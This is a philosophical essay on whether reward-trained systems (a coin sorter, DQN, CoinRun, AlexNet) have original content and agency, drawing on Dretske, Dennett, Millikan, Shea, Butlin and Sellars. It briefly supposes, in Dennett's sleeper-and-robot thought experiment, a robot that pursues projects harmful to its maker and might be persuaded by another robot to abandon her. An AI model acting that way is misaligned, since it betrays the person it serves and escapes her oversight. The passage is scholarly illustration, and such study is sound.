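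Almost nothing an agent learns from is that reliable. The forgery that the operator always passes has the right weight and stamp, so no state of the sorter guarantees that a coin is legal tender. In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner (2022) develops this problem into a dilemma. If indication requires a perfect correlation during learning, a state can be wrong only after the agent has left its learning environment, yet real learners make mistakes while learning. If a weaker correlation is enough, mistakes during learning are possible, but the state then indicates many things to different degrees, and something has to determine which of them it represents. In Buckner's example, one state of a bird might indicate a housefly, a fly, prey, or a small dark moving speck.

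Lockery and Stich describe an operant conditioning experiment in which a rat sometimes gets food for pressing a lever when a light flashes. If the rat's internal state stood only for the flashes that went with food, the state would be wrong whenever the rat pressed and got nothing. They think the state obviously stands for the light, which the rat can detect, and not for the rewarded flashes, which only the experimenter can pick out. But if the state stands for whatever triggers it, it can never be wrong.

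Dretske never defined function explicitly, so his book doesn't settle how to describe such cases. One could drop the notion of function and explain the rat's behaviour using only the facts about which conditions in the world have gone with activity in a neural circuit and which movement that activity produces. But neither fact would make the activity right or wrong about anything, so the explanation would no longer involve content.

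Lockery and Stich concluded that Dretske's account is useful for studying animals but is not a model of human belief. Oedipus believed that Jocasta would be a good person to marry, but not that his mother would be, although they were the same woman. Someone may believe that the stone in a ring is a diamond without being able to tell diamonds from fakes. A correlation between an internal state and the world seems too coarse to capture such distinctions. But Dretske's account does help explain why one rat presses a lever when the light comes on and its identical twin doesn't. A description of their circuits would show that they differ, but explaining why they differ requires knowing the rats' histories.

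Ludwig raises a different objection, about timing. On Dretske's account, a state acquires its function by coming to control a movement, so the function comes too late to explain how the state gained that control. The state gained it because it had already indicated the feature. A defender could say that mentioning the function at least points us to this earlier fact, but Ludwig asks why we shouldn't then cite the earlier fact directly. I find this convincing as an objection to Dretske's theory of explanation, but it shows only that the state's content doesn't cause the behaviour, not that the state has no content.

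Ludwig also points out that a belief isn't tied to one behaviour. If you believe that someone has insulted you, you may hit them, plot against them or do nothing, depending on what else you believe and want. So learning cannot have recruited the belief to cause one type of movement. The sorter avoids this problem because its state has only one function. A game-playing network probably doesn't, since a feature that responds to enemies may contribute to jumping in one situation and waiting in another. Dretske could say that learning recruits such a state for a general role rather than for a particular movement. Ludwig doubts that simple reinforcement could do this, because it depends only on what reaches the animal's senses, not on the distant things the animal's states are about. Training a layered network adjusts a feature's effects across many situations at once. This answers part of the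 objection but doesn't explain how the feature's content could determine its role.

### Other ways to give a state a function

Dretske's theory is one of several teleological theories of content, which hold that what a mental state represents depends at least partly on functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most defenders of these theories take a thing's function to be whatever natural selection, or a similar process, selected it for. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive and reproduce. A damaged heart that no longer pumps still has that function, and this is how the theories allow for error without an interpreter. Someone who calls the heart defective in this sense is only comparing what it does with what earlier hearts were selected for, which doesn't imply that anyone ought to do anything.

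A teleological theory can allow a signal to mean something without being perfectly correlated with it. Ruth Millikan, an American philosopher, starts from how a signal's receivers use it. When a beaver splashes its tail, nearby beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors when there was danger, so the splash means that there is danger at that place and time. It can mean this despite many false alarms, because danger only has to have been present often enough to make diving worthwhile.

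In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) treats learning from feedback as one of three processes that can give a system's behaviour a function, along with natural selection and the survival of an individual organism. In each case, the system now tends to produce an outcome partly because producing it in the past had certain effects. If a child learns to clap because it makes a parent smile, then making the parent smile is a function of the clapping, whatever role evolution played. Learning can even create functions that work against survival, as when a rat learns to press a lever that stimulates the reward centres of its brain.

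Shea also requires the outcome to be robust, meaning that the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant conditions. He assigns functions to what the whole system does, whereas Dretske assigned them to the indicator. A state has content when its relation to the world helps to explain how the system achieves the outcome. The state only has to change the probability of some condition, not guarantee it. The sorter is a marginal case, since it does little more than open a gate when two readings are high enough. The CoinRun agent is a much better case, because it reached the far right of thousands of different levels, past different enemies and obstacles, and training had rewarded it for getting there.

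Buckner holds that the content of a representation is whatever learning tends to make it track more accurately over time, rather than something fixed by its past. An agent that predicts what it will observe can detect its own mistakes when predictions fail, and it then revises its representations. For example, someone who bites into a wax apple, having taken it for a real one, and becomes more careful about apples has a concept whose content is apples, even though they have so far applied it to some wax fruit as well. Buckner intends this account for flexible learners and allows that simple conditioning may produce a more basic kind of content.

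Shea gives two objections to forward-looking theories of function, specifically those based on future survival or reproduction. First, almost anything a system does would help it in some circumstances, so such theories assign far too many functions. Second, a benefit that hasn't happened yet can't explain why the system behaves as it does now. The first objection applies less to Buckner's theory, which counts only the agent's own ways of correcting itself. The second counts somewhat against it, but Buckner could reply that the disposition to correct errors exists now, even if the corrections don't.

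The two approaches differ on the sorter. It makes no predictions about coins, so it can't detect its own mistakes. The operator does that for it, but only until she stops giving rewards. Its "accept" state would therefore have no content of the kind Buckner describes, whereas on Dretske's account its past training would be enough to give the state content. During training, DQN compares its estimates with what follows and corrects them. That is closer to what Buckner has in mind, but DQN estimates future reward, not what will appear on the screen.

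### The image classifier and the supervised mimic

Dretske thought that behaviour controlled by a learned representation was action, so anything capable of it was an agent. Butlin objects that this counts some systems as agents when they are not, such as the image classifier AlexNet. Training gave AlexNet a pattern of internal activity that correlates with pictures of pandas. Because of that correlation, training also preserved the parameters through which the pattern raises the probability of the label "panda". AlexNet therefore meets all of Dretske's conditions, but it pursues no goal, and it would be odd to call it an agent.

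Butlin's amendment requires more of the learning process. An agent must have learned to produce some of its outputs selectively in response to its inputs. The learning must also have been sensitive to instrumental value, Butlin's term for what an output contributes to reward over a whole episode through its effects on later inputs. DQN's learning had this sensitivity, but AlexNet's would have lacked it even if its answers had affected which picture came next, because its training procedure compares each answer only with the correct label.

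An agent doesn't need to represent the consequences of its actions to meet this condition. In Monte Carlo control, a system plays many episodes, averages the total reward that followed each action in each state, and then favours the actions with higher averages. It keeps no record of which states its actions lead to, but those states affect the averages, and Butlin counts this as enough. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), he argues that systems that learn a model of their environment and search ahead in it for the best sequence of actions may even act for reasons. A program that searches a complete model supplied by its programmer doesn't qualify, however good its plans, because it has learned nothing.

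The hardest case for this account is a system that imitates an agent. Suppose we record the move a trained DQN makes in every situation in a game. We then train a second network on this record by supervised learning, with the screen as the input and DQN's move as the correct answer. If the training succeeds, the second network plays exactly as DQN does, including giving up points now to earn more later.

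Butlin denies that this mimic is an agent. Its moves do have instrumental value, and that value explains why they were in the training data. But the learning process that shaped the mimic was not sensitive to that value. If DQN had made pointless moves, the same process would have taught the mimic to make them too. Butlin argues that judging agency instead by what goes on in a system when it acts, such as whether it reasons about what to do, would not separate AlexNet from DQN, since neither does much reasoning before it produces an output.

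This is a claim about agency, and Butlin's paper leaves representation aside. AlexNet's panda pattern could still represent pandas, and the mimic's states could still represent whatever is on the screen. Both systems learned to use internal indicators because of what they indicated, which is all Dretske requires. So the amendment bears more on the aim question than on the source question. If both accounts are right, a system can have representations of its own without goals, and the coin sorter, whose decisions don't affect which coin comes next, may be such a system.

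Butlin draws the same conclusion about language models that have only learned to predict the next word. During that training, the model's predictions don't affect the text that follows, so it can't learn to choose a word for what that word lets it write later. Reinforcement learning on whole answers seems to change this, because each word the model writes becomes part of its input for the next, and the reward depends on the whole answer. Butlin also holds that systems become agents gradually, as the right kind of learning explains more of what they do, and that they remain agents when training stops.

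### Swampman

Dretske, Millikan, Shea and Butlin all make something important depend on history, which has a consequence many people find absurd. In 1987, the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, produces an exact physical duplicate of him. Swampman talks and behaves like Davidson. But nothing selected his internal states for anything and he has never learned anything, so on a historical theory his states seem to have no content. Ludwig similarly argues against Dretske that if you became convinced that someone had existed for exactly five minutes, you would still explain what they did by their reasons.

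Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, explains why someone who thinks content depends on history might accept the consequence. Suppose you are having a heart attack when lightning produces your duplicate, and you both clutch your chests. Something is wrong with your heart, because selection shaped hearts to pump blood and yours is failing to do so. The duplicate's heart has no history that makes pumping blood its job, so it isn't failing by any standard. If content needs standards of correctness, and those standards come from history, then the duplicate's thoughts can't be true or false either.

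Defenders also question whether intuition should count for much here. Millikan and the British philosopher David Papineau regard their theories as accounts of what content is, not of how people use the word. People can recognise water without knowing its chemistry, and they may likewise recognise a thinker without knowing what makes thoughts possible. That is a fair reply to an appeal to intuition alone, but it would be more persuasive if the theory explained something that we couldn't explain without denying that Swampman has thoughts.

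Shea tries to supply such an explanation, and accepts that a swamp creature has no content at first. He imagines two swamp macaques. One reaches for the grapes it sees, and the other reaches 15 degrees to the right of them. When they first appear, he argues, nothing makes one right and the other wrong, so there is no success or failure for representations to explain. After a while, the first has fed itself by reaching for grapes, which helps to explain why it is still there and still reaches for them, and a miss now counts as a failure. Since learning and survival can create functions without evolution, Shea's creatures begin to acquire content soon after they first interact with the world.

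Others think meaning begins earlier or later. Lalor thinks a single act can be enough. If Swampman sees a fly, follows it with his eyes and tries to wave it away, his states are by then about the fly, because contact with it has tied them to his surroundings. But it's hard to see how so short a history could make it a mistake for him to wave at a floating seed later. Millikan and the philosopher Karen Neander held that learning can't get started without an evolutionary history, so Swampman would at best acquire replicas of beliefs. The same would seem to apply to artificial networks, which have no evolutionary history either, although they do have designers. Butlin accepts that Swampman would not immediately be an agent.

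Such a case is less far-fetched for machines. The simple sorter has only three parameters, and an engineer picking numbers at random could choose the same values that another sorter had learned through thousands of rewards. The two machines would make the same decision about every coin. On Dretske's account, the trained machine's "accept" state would represent something and the other's would not. Examining the machines could not show which one had been trained, so a researcher could not settle the source question from a network's parameters and activity alone.

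Copying is a harder case. If an engineer copies the trained sorter's parameters into a new machine, those parameters still result from the rewards that the first machine received, so it seems reasonable to say that the copy inherits the first machine's history. But the supervised mimic's behaviour also derives from a network that learned from reward, and Butlin says that the mimic is not an agent. If a copy of DQN is an agent and the mimic isn't, copying a network's parameters must differ in some relevant way from copying its moves. One possible difference is that a copy keeps the internal structure that reward built, while the mimic has to develop its own structure, which only needs to produce the same moves.

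## Does it matter that a trainer designed the learner and chose the reward?

Unlike Swampman, a trained network has a history, and people made many of the choices in it. Engineers gave the coin sorter its sensors, network and learning rule, and the operator decided what to reward. Some philosophers conclude that any meaning in such a machine comes from the people who made it and use it.

### The argument from design

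An encyclopedia contains information about thousands of things, but only because people made it to inform other people. Dennett imagines putting one on a computer, with a program that answers typed questions. A naive user might think that somebody was answering, but the system would still be a tool, and its answers would be about anything only because of how people use it. A chess program may seem no different. Some of its states are about the position on the board, but its programmers gave it the goal of winning. Dennett rejects this view and calls it a persuasive theme rather than an argument, but one can turn it into an argument about trained agents:

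1. The states of an artefact mean only what its makers and users intend them to mean.
2. A trained agent is an artefact, and other people chose its criterion of success.
3. So any content its states have is derived.

John Searle, a philosopher who argued that running a program is not enough for understanding, held a strong version of the first premise. *Thursday 2/22*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University - Corpus Christi, summarises his view as being that a computer's physics doesn't even contain symbols, and that observers read symbols into it and so give it derived content at most. The philosopher Jerry Fodor agreed with Searle about artefacts. In 1985, Dennett suggested to Fodor that a vending machine accepting a slug was a simple case of misrepresentation. Fodor replied that the case was irrelevant because such machines have only derived content.

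Dretske also took Searle's side, although his own theory explains how a physical system can acquire content by learning. In *Machines and the mental* (1985), he wrote that even the most sophisticated computers lack something essential to a rational agent, because they manipulate symbols without access to what the symbols mean. He argued that if the symbols have meaning only because of people's purposes, that meaning is irrelevant to what the machine does with them. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (1986), he similarly required symbols to have some relevance for the thing that manipulates them.

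A pocket calculator illustrates the complaint. One person uses it to add 7 and 5 sheep, and another uses it to add 7 and 5 pounds. The calculator goes through the same steps for both, and nothing about sheep or pounds has ever affected how it works.

Dennett thinks Dretske confused the requirement that a symbol mean something to a system with the requirement that the system be able to recognise what the symbol means. The second requirement is too strong for Dretske's own purposes. A bird that has learned to eat red pellets probably can't reflect on what its visual states mean, yet those states have content on his theory.

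### Artefacts that learn

The complaint about the calculator does not obviously apply to the sorter. The sorter's weight parameter rose because weight was correlated with reward, so a fact about coins affected how the machine works. Dretske accepted that learning could make this difference. He wrote to Dennett that it was logically possible to create an artefact that acquired original content, but not one that had it when it was created. He thought engineers could only assign functions to a machine's states, however well they foresaw its needs, but that those states could acquire functions of their own once the machine had learned from its environment.

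Dretske's *Can intelligence be artificial?* (1993) seems to withdraw this concession. According to Butlin, Dretske held that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible because intelligence has to be a product of learning, and nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since *Explaining Behavior* mentions learning in artificial neural networks.

The two positions are compatible if "artificial" describes a state rather than the machine that contains it. An engineer who sets the sorter's parameters by hand has made its "accept" state, but an engineer who lets the sorter learn has made only a learner. On this reading, Dretske denied that anyone could manufacture a ready-made mind but left open whether a manufactured thing could acquire one. That would also fit *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works* (2009), where he endorsed the principle in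 the title but admitted that he could not specify the sense in which it was true.

The first premise is therefore ambiguous, because "the states of an artefact" could mean the states its makers put there or any states that arise in it later. The premise is plausible for states that makers put there, such as the bending of a thermostat's metal strip, but much of the internal organisation of a network trained by reward results from what happened after its makers assembled it.

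*Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993) makes it harder to draw a line between built and trained minds. It distinguishes acquiring a state that already represents something from having a state that later comes to represent something. Engineers could therefore give a machine states "destined" to acquire particular content once it starts to interact with the world. Suppose an engineer copies good parameters into a new coin sorter and leaves its learning rule on. The sorter accepts nearly all genuine coins from the first day, so learning changes little, but it would have corrected the parameters if they had been bad. If a state can have a function of its own just because a learning rule would correct it when needed, a built mind may differ from a trained one only by a few days of use.

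### The vending machine's first coin in Panama

Dennett's own reply doesn't depend on learning, because he denies that the vending machine's content is fundamentally different from ours. Suppose its coin tester accepts US quarters for ten years, then someone ships it to Panama, where the first coin it receives and accepts is a quarter-balboa. The device may have correctly detected a quarter-balboa or mistaken it for a US quarter. Examining the device can't settle which, because it could be physically identical to one that the Panamanian government had ordered. Dennett then adds a simple memory, a counter that reads 1,435,792 when the device leaves the United States, but doubts that this settles the question either.

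Dennett says it depends on why the device is there, an answer he credits partly to Millikan. If the holder of Panama's Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, detecting them is now its function, and its first acceptance is correct. If it arrived by accident, the first acceptance means nothing. Later acceptances count as detecting quarter-balboas once somebody has noticed that the device is useful and given it the job.

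Dennett's rule has an awkward result for a machine that has learned. Suppose a coin sorter learned on round pounds in 2016, and in 2018 a dealer in old coins buys it because collectors want round pounds. By Dennett's rule, its "accept" state now detects collectable round pounds. On Dretske's account, the state presumably keeps the function it learned until further learning replaces it. Dretske wanted content to explain why a round pound makes the sorter open its gate, but the dealer's choice explains only why the sorter is in the shop. The vending machine in Dennett's Panama example had learned nothing, so the example is good support for the view that selection can settle what a state detects, but weaker support for letting a new owner's choice override what a machine has learned.

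Dennett applies the same rule to people. Jones, who has often seen horses, travels without knowing it to a planet of "schmorses", animals that only a trained biologist could tell from horses, and looks at one. Fodor and Dretske would say there is a fact about whether Jones wrongly believes he sees a horse or rightly believes he sees a schmorse. Dennett thinks nothing settles this except the sort of consideration that settles what the vending machine detects.

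### The robot and the sleeper

To show why people are no exception, Dennett imagines someone who wants to live in the 25th century and plans to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. She can't rely on her descendants to look after the capsule, so she needs a machine that will protect it and keep it powered. A fixed installation couldn't move if someone decided to build a road through it, so she builds a giant robot that carries the capsule, looks for energy and moves away from danger.

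She can't steer the robot while she sleeps, so it has to make its own plans. Other robots may compete with it for energy and water, and it needs to judge when an alliance is worth the risk. Over four centuries, it will take on projects she never considered. Some will be bad for her, and another robot might persuade it to abandon her.

According to the argument from design, the robot's states have only derived content, because the sleeper built it to serve her purpose. But the biologist Richard Dawkins described living things as survival machines for their genes. Natural selection built human brains because they helped genes to persist, much as the sleeper built the robot to preserve herself. If such an origin makes the robot's content derived, Dennett argues, then human content is derived too, and the only "Unmeant Meaners" are genes, which can't think. He accepts that our content is derived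 in this sense and gives up the idea that anyone has a superior kind.

An obvious reply is that a robot's content can derive from the intentions of the sleeper who designed it, but ours can't derive from the intentions of genes, because genes have none. Dennett grants that natural selection involves no foresight or representation, but answers that it can still favour a design for one reason rather than another. For example, hearts spread because they circulated blood, not because of the rhythm of their beating.

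The reply seems right about the word "derived". If content is derived only when it comes from somebody's intentions, then content produced by natural selection is original. But this doesn't show that the robot lacks anything we have. Suppose an identical robot had evolved by blind variation and selection. By the same reasoning, its states would have original content, as ours do. It would be strange if adding an intelligent designer to the robot's history took that content away.

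Dennett also concludes that if a state's function determines its content, there may be no fact about exactly what the state means, which many of his opponents find harder to accept. Many animals, from fish to humans, have detectors for patterns symmetrical about a vertical axis. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg suggested that, before there were buildings, the usual source of such a pattern was another animal facing the viewer. The detector's signal might therefore mean "vertical symmetry", "someone is looking at you" or "predator, mate or rival". Dennett thinks there is no principle for deciding between these meanings beyond what we can learn from the detector's normal use.

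Millikan (2021), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, agrees that content comes from selection but doesn't accept that selection leaves so much open. She thinks that what selection or learning has selected a state for is often somewhat vague, but that the vagueness is local and most content is determinate within fairly narrow limits. So one can accept Dennett's comparison between natural selection and design and still expect the target question to have an answer. But we can't work out from the comparison alone whether the sorter's "accept" state stands for legal tender or for a certain weight and stamp.

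### Why should learning be special?

A newly hatched cuckoo tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest. It hasn't learned to do this and doesn't know why it does it, but the behaviour has a clear purpose, since the eggs contain rivals for its adoptive parents' attention. Dennett argues that if trial and error within one lifetime can give an internal state a function, trial and error over the history of a species can too. Dretske accepted that his theory left no room for innate beliefs, and said he didn't think there were any.

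Dennett (1991), in *Ways of Establishing Harmony*, extended the challenge from evolution to design. As Butlin reports it, Dennett asked why learning in particular has to establish the relation between conditions in the world, an internal state and behaviour. He returned to Dretske's theory in *Do-It-Yourself Understanding* (1992), whose title fairly describes what Dretske seemed to require. Suppose that an engineer arrives at a trained sorter's parameters by carefully studying how genuine coins differ from worthless ones. It isn't obvious why blind trial and error should confer a meaning that her work does not.

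In his letters to Dennett, Dretske held that the role of beliefs and desires is to explain behaviour that an individual acquired during its own life. Facts about the cuckoo's ancestors explain its wiring. The difference in weight between genuine and worthless coins affected the wiring of the engineer's sorter only because she believed it existed. If she had wrongly thought that all genuine coins were shiny, she would have connected the shininess sensor to the gate. The trained sorter depends on no such belief, because the relation between weight and reward changed its parameters directly.

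Butlin considers another reason to require learning, which is that thermostats and plants would otherwise count as agents. Dretske gives the example of the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Some internal state must therefore vary with the season and cause the change, but few people would say that thought governs the plant's behaviour. Butlin finds it simple but unsatisfying to exclude such cases by requiring learning. He suggests adding an idea from Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, that an autonomous agent must be partly independent of its designers' knowledge. He grants Dretske the learning requirement but says it needs more justification.

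Dretske's answer gives learned states a distinctive role in explaining an individual's behavior, but it doesn't show that evolved or designed states lack content. Shea's theory, which treats evolution and learning as alternative sources of function, seems better on this point. The dispute matters less for trained agents than for cuckoos. Dretske's theory gives the trained sorter's state original content. Dennett holds that the sorter's content has the same status as ours, and that neither is original in the sense his opponents want. Neither view supports treating a trained agent's states as meaningful only to its owners.

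In *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) asks what practical difference intrinsic content would make. He was working with the team building Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT designed to learn through a long "infancy". He wrote that the team would not be impressed by a warning that Cog would lack intrinsic content without some further feature. They would want to know whether Cog would blunder about or fail to acquire some skill without that feature. Engineers can reasonably ask this, but the question doesn't refute Dretske. He could accept that the trained sorter and the hand-wired one perform equally well, because his claim is about why each accepts the coins it does.

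### Choosing the criterion and selecting the states

The operator chose what counted as success for the sorter, but she did not choose which sensor would control the gate. Her rewards, the coins, the learning rule and the starting parameters together determined that.

The trainer's other beliefs make little difference to what the sorter learns. If she expects it to recognise good coins by their shine, but gives the same rewards for the same acceptances and the random factors in training are the same, it still learns to rely on weight and stamp. An engineer with the same mistaken belief who set the parameters by hand would have built a detector of shiny objects. The argument from design is therefore convincing when a maker wires up a state because of what she thinks it indicates, but much less so when she rewards behaviour and lets the learning rule determine the states.

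The trainer's choice of criterion affects what the sorter's state comes to indicate. If she rewarded it for accepting shiny objects, it would learn to rely on shine. But psychologists also choose what earns food in their experiments. When a rat learns to press a lever when a light comes on, its perception of the light doesn't get its content from the psychologist's intentions. So the fact that someone else chose the criterion isn't enough to make content derived.

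A defender of the argument can reply that food was rewarding for the rat before it met the psychologist, whereas a reward of +1 reinforces the sorter's behaviour only because of how an engineer wrote the learning rule. If she had reversed one sign in the rule, the sorter would have learned to accept whatever the operator penalised. People therefore chose both what the sorter is rewarded for and how reward affects its learning.

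This difference is real, but it seems to bear more on the aim question than on the source question. Suppose someone bred rats to find a bitter taste rewarding and then used that taste to teach them about the light. The breeder would have decided what counts as a reward for them, as the engineer did for the sorter. But the rats would still see the light, and learning would still connect that perception to the lever because of what it indicated. This leaves open whether an agent can have aims of its own when others specified its reward in advance.

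A trainer can also do the selecting herself. Suppose an engineer makes a thousand sorters with random parameters, tests them all and keeps the best. She keeps that machine because its "accept" state indicates good coins, but the state controls the gate because of parameters set by chance. The sorter meets Dennett's condition, because she selected it for detecting good coins, but not Dretske's. Training by reward is different because each reward changes the connections inside a single machine.

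Engineers also decide when training ends. Dretske's theory seems to require that a state can be wrong only after the learning period, so something has to mark the end of that period, and Fodor asked whether anything does. For many artificial networks, the learning period ends when engineers stop training and fix the parameters. But they may stop because of cost or a deadline, and it would be odd if that made it possible for a state to be mistaken.

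The operator's intentions can still determine what part of the machine means. Suppose she connects the "accept" state to a lamp and labels it "legal tender". The lamp then means that the coin is legal tender, because she and her customers use it that way, and it is wrong when it lights up for a forgery. The internal state might have acquired a different content through learning, such as that the coin has a certain weight and stamp. In that case, when a forgery has that weight and stamp, the lamp is wrong but the internal state is right. One machine can have both derived and original content, so showing that a trained agent has derived content doesn't show that it lacks original content.

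### Whose agency?

Some philosophers make a similar argument about action. *Machine Intentions* (Berkich, 2018) describes the sceptical view that a machine's agency is at most derived from its designer's, because the design specification completely determines the machine's purpose and function. On this view, a Mars rover's actions are only an extension of its builders' agency, even if the rover sometimes surprises them.

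Berkich examines the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker's 1981 argument that computers can't act. She held that acting requires the ability to form intentions. Forming an intention means thinking, with approval, "I shall do this", and so requires a first-person perspective, the ability to think of oneself as oneself. Thinking about a person who happens to be oneself isn't enough. Oedipus, for example, demanded that someone find Laius's killer without realising that he was the killer. Baker held that no amount of rule-governed information processing could produce a first-person perspective.

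Berkich replies that intentions don't require self-consciousness. A caveman who sees a sabre-toothed tiger climbs a tree because he believes that climbing will get him away from it. If he first had to think "I shall climb this tree", he might lose the seconds he needed. He must represent himself in some way, but not self-consciously. Baker herself later allowed that a dog can reason from its own point of view about where to dig for its bone, without any concept of itself. She also came to deny that being made by people for a purpose makes artefacts inferior to natural objects. These points remove an obstacle to machine agency, but they don't show that any existing machine is an agent.

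Training by reward casts doubt on the idea that the design specification determines everything. Nobody intended the CoinRun agent to ignore the coin and run past it, so it is hard to see whose agency the run extended. The sceptic could accept a surprising way of doing what the designers wanted, but this run wasn't one. It was a malfunction by the researchers' standard, but that standard doesn't explain where the agent went.

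In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa defends a more moderate view. AI systems can have a kind of agency, but it depends on human goals, and any goals they set for themselves are sub-goals that serve the ones in their design. A program that monitors someone's mental health may learn new warning signs, but it does so because its designers wanted people to get help. Even artificial organisms that could reproduce would do so to serve a research project, whereas survival and reproduction are animals' own goals. Popa's main concern is moral responsibility, and it is reasonable to hold designers responsible for what they chose to build. But the view fits CoinRun badly as a general account of what trained agents pursue. The agent's tendency to run right began as a way to reach the coin, but it persisted when it no longer served that goal.

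In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) question whether there is an absolute fact about agency that could make either side right. They define an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to what it observes in pursuit of that goal. They argue that each of these four conditions depends on an arbitrary choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

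One could draw an agent's boundary around a whole neural network or only its last few layers. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables one includes in a causal model. Goals are too easy to find, since even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° could have that as its goal. A fixed policy adapts if adapting means changing output in response to input, but not if it means coming to respond differently to the same input.

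Whether the sorter's criterion of success comes from outside depends on what counts as part of the sorter. If only the network counts, the operator and the learning rule are part of its environment, and they supply the criterion. If the rule and the operator count too, the criterion comes from within, and it makes little sense to ask whether the sorter follows its own standard or its trainer's, because the trainer is part of the sorter.

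But some frames are better than others, and Abel and colleagues suggest choosing them by how well they predict or explain. They argue philosophically that agency is relative to a frame, but they don't formally prove it. A boundary that includes the operator would be a poor choice for predicting what the sorter does after she has gone home. Wherever we draw the boundary, the sorter came to rely on weight because heavy coins earned reward, which raised its weight parameter.

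## What does a learner represent when the rule it is taught is a convention?

In 2016 the operator rewarded the coin sorter for accepting round pounds because they were legal tender, not because she cared about weight itself. The coins lost that status in October 2017, but their weight and stamp stayed the same.

A bird that learns to eat red pellets has an easier task than the coin sorter. The bird sees only the colour, but the pellets are worth eating because of what they contain, which a chemist could detect without knowing anything about the bird. A coin is legal tender only because of a statute and the people who go along with it, so a better sensor aimed at the coin would not help the sorter. During training, the law affects the sorter indirectly by influencing which acceptances the operator rewards. That influence ends when she stops giving rewards.

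*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) follows Millikan in defining a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. Shopkeepers took round pounds largely because other people had always taken them. The sorter never observes other people, so it is hard to see how one of its states could be about a convention. Yet the operator has good reason to say that the sorter misclassifies a round pound in 2018.

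### Sellars's regress

Teaching a convention might seem to mean teaching a rule, which the learner then obeys. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, in *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954), examined this idea for the case of language. He found it plausible that learning a language is learning to obey the rules for using its expressions, but thought that this view, taken as it stands, faces an "obvious and devastating refutation":

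1. To obey a rule, and not just happen to do what it requires, a learner must understand the rule.
2. A rule for using a word is a sentence about that word, so it belongs to a language in which people can talk about the word.
3. To learn a first language by obeying its rules, a learner would already have to know the language that states them.
4. Learning that language would require knowing another one, and so on without end.

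If people learned languages this way, nobody could have learned one. The regress doesn't prevent a manager from telling an English-speaking cashier to take only legal tender, because the cashier already has a language. But not all rule-governed behaviour can begin with instructions in a language the learner already has, and the sorter's behaviour certainly can't.

Sellars wanted to describe a child's relation to the rules of language as something between merely conforming to them and obeying them. A planet merely conforms to the laws of motion, so it can't get anything wrong. Sellars found an example of the middle case in bees. A forager that has discovered nectar returns to the hive and dances, and its turns and wiggles depend on where the food is. The bee has no plan of the dance in mind, but each move still occurs because it belongs to the dance, since bees that danced this way helped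 their colonies find food and survive. Sellars thought that learning could do for an individual what evolution had done for the bees.

Sellars called the result pattern-governed behaviour. By his 1974 definition, quoted in Akagi's *Sellars on Functionalism and Normativity* (2009), the behaviour fits a pattern because reinforcement has strengthened the tendency to fit it and extinguished tendencies to depart from it, not because of an intention to produce the pattern. This is close to a description of training by reward. The sorter never has to represent a rule about legal tender, so the regress doesn't arise.

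Akagi also counts the chiming of a well-kept clock as pattern-governed, because its designer, maker and keeper all select for the right timing, whereas nothing selects for the constant acceleration of a falling body. The clock fits the definition less well than the sorter does, since nobody reinforces a clock's behaviour.

The definition assumes we can tell which pattern the reinforcement favoured, but the operator's rewards in 2016 fitted both legal tender and a certain weight and stamp. To choose between these patterns, we have to ask why she gave the rewards, and Sellars's later work does take the trainer into account.

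### What ought to be and what one ought to do

In *Language as Thought and as Communication* (1969), Sellars distinguished rules about what one ought to do from rules about what ought to be. Akagi calls the first rules of action and the second rules of criticism. "If one has made a promise, one ought to keep it" is a rule of action. To satisfy it, an agent has to act because of the rule, and so has to grasp it. Sellars's examples of rules of criticism are that clocks ought to strike on the quarter hour and that one ought to feel sympathy for the bereaved. A clock can't act, and feeling sympathy isn't an action, but a clock or a mourner's friend can still fail to be as the rule requires.

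Sellars explained how people teach a language by connecting two kinds of rule. A rule of criticism is about how things ought to be, for example that clocks ought to strike on the quarter hour. It implies a rule of action, that somebody ought to make sure they do. Parents know that a speaker ought to be ready to call red things red in daylight. They follow the rule of action by bringing this about in their child, encouraging some responses and correcting others. At first the child only learns to satisfy the rule of criticism, and her responses are correct or incorrect by a rule she doesn't yet understand. Later she can state the rule, criticise her own speech and teach other children. The language can therefore pass from one generation to the next without any learner having to begin by obeying rules.

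Likewise, a coin sorter ought to accept only legal tender, and its operator ought to make sure that it does. If a customer inserts a round pound the day after the coin is withdrawn, the sorter accepts it and so is no longer as it ought to be. It hasn't broken a rule of action, because it was never able to follow one. If anyone has broken such a rule, it is the operator, who should have retrained the sorter or switched it off. She also trains the sorter badly when she rewards it for accepting the forgery that she always passes. The sorter then does what she taught it to do, but it still isn't as a coin sorter ought to be.

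Sellars's distinction explains how a trainee can be subject to a standard that it doesn't represent. But something can fall short of a rule of criticism without being mistaken. A clock that strikes the hour ten minutes late is out of order, but only someone who relies on it has a false belief about the time. Similarly, the rule about coin sorters gives us a reason to call the 2018 acceptance incorrect, but it doesn't give the sorter's internal state any content.

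### From fitting a rule to following it

A cashier who hears that the round pound is no longer legal tender can refuse the next one that a customer offers. The sorter can change only through further rewards. Suppose that it accepts 99% of round pounds, that only round pounds now arrive, and that the operator gives −1 for every acceptance. With the readings of 2 and 1, the adjustable constant and the step size of 0.1 from the earlier example, the average change in the sorter's internal state z after each coin is

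Δz = −0.1 × (2² + 1² + 1²) × p(1 − p) = −0.6 × p(1 − p)

where p is the probability of acceptance. At this rate, the sorter needs about 180 coins before it accepts only half of them, and about 360 before it rejects 99%. Almost half of the first 180 go on the fall from 99% to 98%, because p(1 − p) is very small when the sorter nearly always does the same thing.

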